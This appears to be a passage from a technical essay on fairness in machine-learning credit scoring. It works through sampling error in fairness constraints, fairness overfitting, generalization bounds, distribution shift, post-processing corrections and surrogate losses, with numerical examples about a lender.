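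Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the Adult data and checked calibration by gender and race. In every tenth of the score range, the groups' confidence intervals for the share with high incomes overlapped, even when the model could not use gender or race. With more training data, differences between groups with the same score shrank, but the violation of equalized odds did not. Using fewer features or heavier regularization increased the differences between groups with the same score.

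*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) extends the idea to many overlapping groups, showing that the best network of a suitable size is calibrated for every group that a smaller network can identify. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that this result assumes training can find the best network, which is computationally intractable.

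Leaving out a fairness constraint is also a choice of inductive bias. A lender that omits a parity constraint keeps scoring functions whose averages differ between groups in its hypothesis class, and minimizing error selects one of them whenever repayment rates differ and the features reveal the group. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate fairness criterion only where one would expect unconstrained learning to be fair with enough data. Calibration also depends on accurate records, since a score can match records that omit some borrowers who repaid and still be too low.

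## Limits that come from estimating the fair set and optimizing over it

A lender can fix an ordinary hypothesis class before it sees any data, but it has to use its records to estimate the fair set for a group criterion. The estimated set may include unfair models and exclude fair ones. Even with a good estimate, training may not find the best fair model.

### Sampling error in the fair set

Suppose the records contain 1,000 repayers from group $a$ and 50 from group $b$, and a classifier's true positive rate is 80% in both groups. The estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of

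$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}\approx0.058,$$

so its 95% margin of error is about 0.11. Nearly all of this comes from the 50 repayers in group $b$. Another 1,000 repayers from group $a$ would leave the margin at 0.11, while another 150 from group $b$ would reduce it to 0.06.

If the lender accepts measured gaps of up to two points, it will wrongly exclude this classifier about three times out of four. It will also admit some unfair classifiers. A classifier with true positive rates of 80% and 65% has about a 2% chance of passing. If the lender considers 100 such classifiers and their sampling errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. Training then picks the most accurate classifier that passed, which may have done so by luck.

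Requiring exact equality makes the estimate even less stable. If group $b$ had 51 repayers instead of 50, a classifier without randomization could have equal rates only by approving all the recorded repayers or none, because no other fraction with denominator 51 equals one with denominator 1,000. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) make this point with groups of two and three people in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, and therefore allow a tolerance.

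They also work out how much data a lender needs to check equalized odds. Their test rejects a classifier if its measured gap in true or false positive rates exceeds $\alpha/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it correctly distinguishes a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least $\alpha$ if

$$n>\frac{16\ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2P_{\min}},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the population share of the smallest of four cells, the repayers and defaulters in each group. For a gap of ten points, 95% confidence and a smallest cell of 5%, the formula requires about 207,000 people, 10,000 of them in that cell. This is very cautious, since the normal approximation suggests that a few hundred in the smallest cell would be enough. But both calculations agree that detecting a gap half as large takes four times as much data, and that halving the smallest cell's share doubles the number of people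 needed.

### Fairness overfitting

Fairness overfitting occurs when a model meets a fairness constraint on the training data but violates it on new data. Very flexible models are especially prone to it. A model that fits every training label approves every recorded repayer and rejects every recorded defaulter. Its true positive rate on the training data is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity there. The constraint doesn't rule this model out, and a penalty on the measured gap would be zero. On new applicants, its true positive rates could still be 85% in one group and 60% in the other.

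A model that has memorized who repaid in the training data approves each group at its recorded repayment rate, so it violates demographic parity when those rates differ. It can satisfy parity on that data by changing its decisions about a few memorized people. If 50 of 100 people in one group repaid and 40 of 100 in the other, it only has to reject ten repayers from the first group, which need not affect its decisions about anyone new.

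Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for this effect in neural networks trained on the COMPAS data by comparing the demographic parity gap on training data with the gap on new data. The gap was larger on new data both for networks trained only for accuracy and for networks trained with any of three fairness penalties, particularly when training examples were few. Some penalties slightly reduced the overfitting, but others made it worse, in some cases doubling it.

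One remedy is to use a smaller hypothesis class. Woodworth and colleagues bound the true disparity of a classifier trained under a fairness tolerance, and their bound grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Donini and colleagues proved that constrained training is consistent for classes of limited complexity, but consistency describes what happens as the sample grows and doesn't limit how unfair a model trained on a given sample may be.

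### How much a model reveals about its training data

Laakom and colleagues' bounds depend on how much the trained model reveals about its training sample instead of on the size of the class. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the model and the training applicants' features and groups, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For demographic parity with fixed group sizes $n_a$ and $n_b$, the simplest bound on the expected increase in the gap is

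$$\sqrt{\frac n2}\left(\frac1{n_a+2}+\frac1{n_b+2}\right)\sqrt I.$$

With one nat of information, the bound is 9 percentage points for two groups of 500 and 45 points for groups of 950 and 50. The bound for equalized odds depends on the smallest of the four cells. Both bounds assume that the training and new data come from the same population.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for a large network, so Laakom and colleagues also derive computable bounds. They arrange people in pairs and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair to train on. They then estimate how much the difference in measured disparity reveals about the coin tosses. If it reveals little, the model cannot have overfitted much. These bounds followed the actual overfitting closely, but each plotted point required 1,050 runs. The bounds also describe an algorithm's average behavior over many samples, so they can't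 be used to certify a particular model.

Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group, since the bounds are smallest when the groups are the same size. The table shows the resulting disparity between men and women on COMPAS test data, in percentage points, for three penalties on the dependence between predictions and gender.

| Penalty | 250 examples, ordinary batches | 250 examples, balanced | 2,500 examples, ordinary batches | 2,500 examples, balanced |
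|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing the batches reduced the disparity on test data in every case, sometimes by a factor of about ten. These figures don't measure how much the disparity grew from training to test data. With HSIC and ordinary batches, ten times as much data barely reduced the disparity, so overfitting probably didn't cause most of it. Balanced batches may have helped mainly by making the penalty more effective.

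### Accuracy and fairness generalize separately

A fair model may stay fair on new data but lose accuracy, or the reverse. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) gives a separate bound for each failure.

For fairness, let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on the information that the model reveals about the training applicants' features and groups, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the groups' shares of the population. The expected difference between the true and measured demographic parity gaps is at most

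$$\left(\frac1{p_a}+\frac1{p_b}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\ln2}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 applicants and $\kappa=10$, the bound is 9 points for groups of equal size and 49 points if one group makes up 5% of applicants. The formula assumes that the lender knows the groups' true shares. For a small group, halving its share roughly quadruples the sample needed to keep the bound the same. Zamani and colleagues attribute this to the larger range and variance of a small group's weighted average, but the variance alone would only double the required sample, as in Woodworth and colleagues' test.

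The bound also covers lenders that reuse their records. If a lender updates a model 20 times on the same data and each update reveals at most half a nat beyond the earlier ones, $\kappa$ is 10. The lender can then choose any of the 20 versions without increasing $\kappa$. But if it also consults fairness statistics for each group while updating, $\kappa$ must include the information in those statistics too.

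For accuracy, Zamani and colleagues limit only what the model reveals about the training applicants' *groups*, to $\epsilon$ nats. Let $T$ be the data that determine the loss and $S$ the group. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the training error and the true error is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\min\{H(T),\;H(T\mid S)+\epsilon/n\}},$$

where $H(T\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $T$ once the group is known. A lender's loss depends on both features and repayment, so $T$ has to include both. If $T$ contains even one yes-or-no fact that is as unpredictable as a coin toss given the group, the bound is at least 0.59 at every sample size. A model can memorize such facts without revealing anyone's group. Zamani and colleagues add that a large bound does not mean that a particular model overfits, and that limiting what the model reveals about $T$ directly can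 make the bound shrink.

They call the limit on information about groups "bounded demographic parity", but a rule can meet this limit and still violate demographic parity as defined here. Suppose a lender decides, before seeing any data, to approve everyone in group $a$ and no one in group $b$. This rule contains no information about the training sample, so it meets the limit with $\epsilon=0$, but its disparity is 100 percentage points.

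### Guarantees for a trained model

A lender usually wants a guarantee for the model it has trained. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives one that holds with high probability over the training sample. The lender chooses one probability distribution over classifiers, the prior, before seeing the data and another, the posterior, afterward. The guarantee weakens as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior grows.

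Bastian and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits for each group's rate and take the largest gap that these limits allow. In the example with 1,000 and 50 repayers and measured true positive rates of 80%, the gap is guaranteed at 95% confidence to be at most about 30 points if the KL divergence is 0 and 40 points if it is 5. Both limits are much larger than the earlier margin of 11 points, partly because the guarantee must hold for every posterior at once.

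The basic version covers a lender that draws a classifier at random from the posterior. Drawing at random can hide unfairness. Suppose one classifier approves only group $a$, another approves only group $b$, and the lender tosses a coin to choose between them. The disparity is zero when averaged over the toss, but if the lender tosses the coin once and uses the same classifier for everyone, it rejects an entire group.

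Bastian and colleagues therefore extend the guarantee to a weighted majority vote, which involves no randomness. Let $\bar r$ be the average weighted share of voters that reject an applicant. Let $c_0$ be the same average among applicants whom the majority approves, and $c_1$ the average among those it rejects. The majority's rejection rate is then

$$\frac{\bar r-c_0}{c_1-c_0}.$$

For example, the majority rejects 20% of applicants when $\bar r=0.3$, $c_0=0.2$ and $c_1=0.7$. The lender does not know the true $c_0$ and $c_1$, so Bastian and colleagues use the most extreme values that the voters' weights allow.

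The training algorithm minimizes a weighted sum of the guaranteed limits on error and disparity. The table shows these limits for the models with the best fairness guarantee, where fairness means demographic parity between men and women.

| Data and model | Limit on error | Limit on disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, majority vote | 21.5% | 5.3 points |
| Adult, random classifier | 43.9% | 4.6 points |
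| COMPAS, majority vote | 40.3% | 24.2 points |
| COMPAS, random classifier | 52.6% | 13.0 points |

The Adult data cover 48,842 people and the COMPAS data 5,278, which helps explain why the disparity limits are much tighter for Adult. Predicting the same outcome for everyone would produce no disparity, but it would be wrong about 24% of people in Adult and 47% in COMPAS. The majority votes have better error guarantees than these rates, but the random classifiers do not. A tight fairness guarantee therefore means little unless the lender also reports an accuracy guarantee.

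### When the population changes

All these fairness guarantees assume that future applicants come from the same population as the training data. If the population changes, the same classifier can fall outside the fair set.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, and half of each group would repay. It then approves 50% of each group, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Now suppose only a quarter of group $b$'s applicants would repay, while repayers and defaulters look the same to the lender as before. The lender still satisfies equal opportunity, but it approves only 35% of group $b$, which violates demographic parity by 15 percentage points.

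A different change can break equal opportunity and leave demographic parity intact. In the earlier example of strong and weak applicants, who repay at rates of 70% and 30%, approving only the strong half of each group gives a true positive rate of 70% in both groups. If a local recession then lowers repayment among group $b$'s strong applicants to 30%, the lender still approves half of each group, but group $b$'s true positive rate falls to 50% because half of its repayers are now weak applicants.

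| What changes | Can demographic parity fail? | Can equal opportunity fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' shares of applicants | No | No |
| A group's repayment rate, with repayers and defaulters looking the same | Yes | No |
| Who repays, with the same applicants | No | Yes |
| The characteristics of a group's applicants | Yes | Yes |

The subpopulation shifts that Maity and colleagues study change only the sizes of the four cells, so the fair set for equalized odds stays the same. Other shifts require the lender to estimate the fair set again. With a distribution-free restriction such as monotonicity, the lender never has to re-estimate the set.

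Zamani and colleagues extend their bound on prediction error to data that arrive in independent stages from different populations. The bound covers the average error over those stages, weighted by sample size. A lender that trains on three years of records gets a guarantee for the mixture of those three years, but not for the fourth year. They state that the result does not protect against adversarial changes in the population.

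### Training first and correcting afterward

A lender might avoid searching the estimated fair set by training an ordinary classifier and then adjusting its decisions for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method, and it works well if the lender first finds the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying. Woodworth and colleagues show that it can fail badly without that estimate.

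In a version of their example, half of all applicants repay. Group $a$ contains 95% of the repayers and 5% of the defaulters. In both groups, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have high savings. A lender that minimizes mistakes approves everyone in group $a$ and no one in group $b$, which misclassifies 5% of applicants. The correction uses only this decision and the applicant's group, so it cannot distinguish between members of the same group. To satisfy equalized odds, it has to give everyone the same chance of approval, which raises the error to 50%. Approving only the applicants with high savings would have satisfied equalized odds with an error of 10%.

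Training with squared loss avoids this failure if the lender can use any function of savings and group, because the estimated probabilities still vary with savings. But if the lender has to use a scorecard with a single feature, training selects group membership, which has a squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for savings. This restriction removes the savings information that the correction needs, so the correction again gives everyone the same score, with a squared error of 0.25.

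Woodworth and colleagues' alternative takes fairness into account in both steps:

1. On half of the records, find the classifier in the class with the fewest mistakes among those whose measured gap is within a tolerance.
2. On the other half, choose four probabilities, one for each combination of the classifier's decision and the applicant's group, and approve applicants at random with those probabilities. Choose them to minimize mistakes within a second tolerance.

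Removing a gap of $\alpha$ provably adds at most $\alpha$ to the error rate. If the first step leaves a gap of five points, an exact correction adds at most five points of error, whereas the correction in the example had to remove a gap of 100 points. The second step sets only four numbers, so the remaining disparity does not grow with the complexity of the hypothesis class. This disparity is of order $1/\sqrt{nP_{\min}}$, about the smallest the lender could detect in a single classifier. However, the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and identical applicants may get different decisions.

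The first step is also computationally intractable for almost any interesting class, because it minimizes the number of mistakes. A convex loss doesn't fix this if decisions must still be fair. Under the standard assumption that certain logic problems are hard, Woodworth and colleagues prove that a lender would need exponential time in the worst case to get within 1/8 of the hinge loss of the best fair linear classifier, even with a fairness tolerance of just under 12.5 points. In their construction, outcomes in one group are known to be intractable to predict, and outcomes in the other are so easy to predict that a fair classifier must predict well in both. This difficulty is separate from the duality gaps that penalties can leave.

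To make the problem tractable, they propose a weaker criterion called equalized correlations:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f,A)\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Cov}(f,Y)\operatorname{Cov}(Y,A).$$

For linear scores this is one linear equation, as in Donini and colleagues' method. Here the lender loses nothing by correcting afterward, provided it first fits ordinary least squares to all the features, including the group. With the variables in the example coded as 1 and −1, least squares gives savings a weight of 0.32 and group membership 0.67. The correction changes these weights to 0.80 and 0, so the lender decides by savings alone. For linear scores, equalized correlations implies equalized odds if the features, group and outcome are jointly normal, but not in general.

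### Surrogate losses over restricted sets

Kitagawa and colleagues found that when a fairness rule excludes the Bayes model, hinge losses are the only surrogate losses that reliably lead to the best permitted decisions. This is because losses differ in how much weight they give one applicant relative to another.

Suppose 80% of applicants are married and 60% of them repay, while the other 20% are unmarried and 20% of them repay. The lender knows nothing else about the applicants and must make the same decision for both types. Approving everyone is wrong 48% of the time and rejecting everyone is wrong 52% of the time, so the lender should approve everyone. The table shows how much the average loss changes when the lender approves each type instead of rejecting it, if the lender chooses the best score with the required sign.

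| Loss | Married applicants | Unmarried applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Hinge | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Exponential | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Logistic | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A negative total favors approval. The exponential, logistic and quadratic losses give too little weight to married applicants, whose chance of repaying is close to 50%, so they lead the lender to reject everyone. Without the rule, every loss in the table would lead the lender to approve married applicants and reject unmarried ones. Approving rather than rejecting an applicant whose chance of repaying is $\eta$ changes the expected number of mistakes by $1-2\eta$. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that a surrogate loss ranks all sets of decisions correctly in every population only if approval changes its expected value by an amount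 proportional to $1-2\eta$. The result also holds when some mistakes cost the lender more than others.

For the hinge loss, they also prove that

$$R(f)-\inf_{g} R(g)\le R_{\text{hinge}}(f)-\inf_{g} R_{\text{hinge}}(g),$$

where $R$ is the share of mistakes and both infima are over all scores, between −1 and 1, that produce permitted decisions. A lender that comes within 0.01 of the lowest hinge loss therefore makes at most one percentage point more mistakes than necessary.

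This guarantee can fail when the lender searches a convex subset instead, even one that contains the best rule. Suppose half of applicants have low savings and always repay, and half have high savings and never repay. If scores may not fall as savings rise, the lender can do no better than treat everyone alike and be wrong half the time. Giving everyone a score of zero does this and has a hinge loss of 1. Scores of −0.01 for low savings and 0.01 for high savings have a hinge loss of 1.01, but a lender using them approves only the defaulters and is wrong about everyone. So an optimizer that stops slightly too early can do much worse than one that reaches the exact minimum.

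For exact minimization, Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions under which a smaller set of scores is safe. First, applying any cutoff to any score in the set must produce permitted decisions. Second, for every permitted way of approving and rejecting applicants, the set must contain the score that is 1 for those approved and −1 for those rejected. Non-decreasing scores meet both conditions, but linear scores generally fail the second. For demographic parity, scores with the same distribution in both groups meet both. However, these scores do not form a convex set, and neither do the scores that give equal approval rates, so the lender still has no efficient way to search them.
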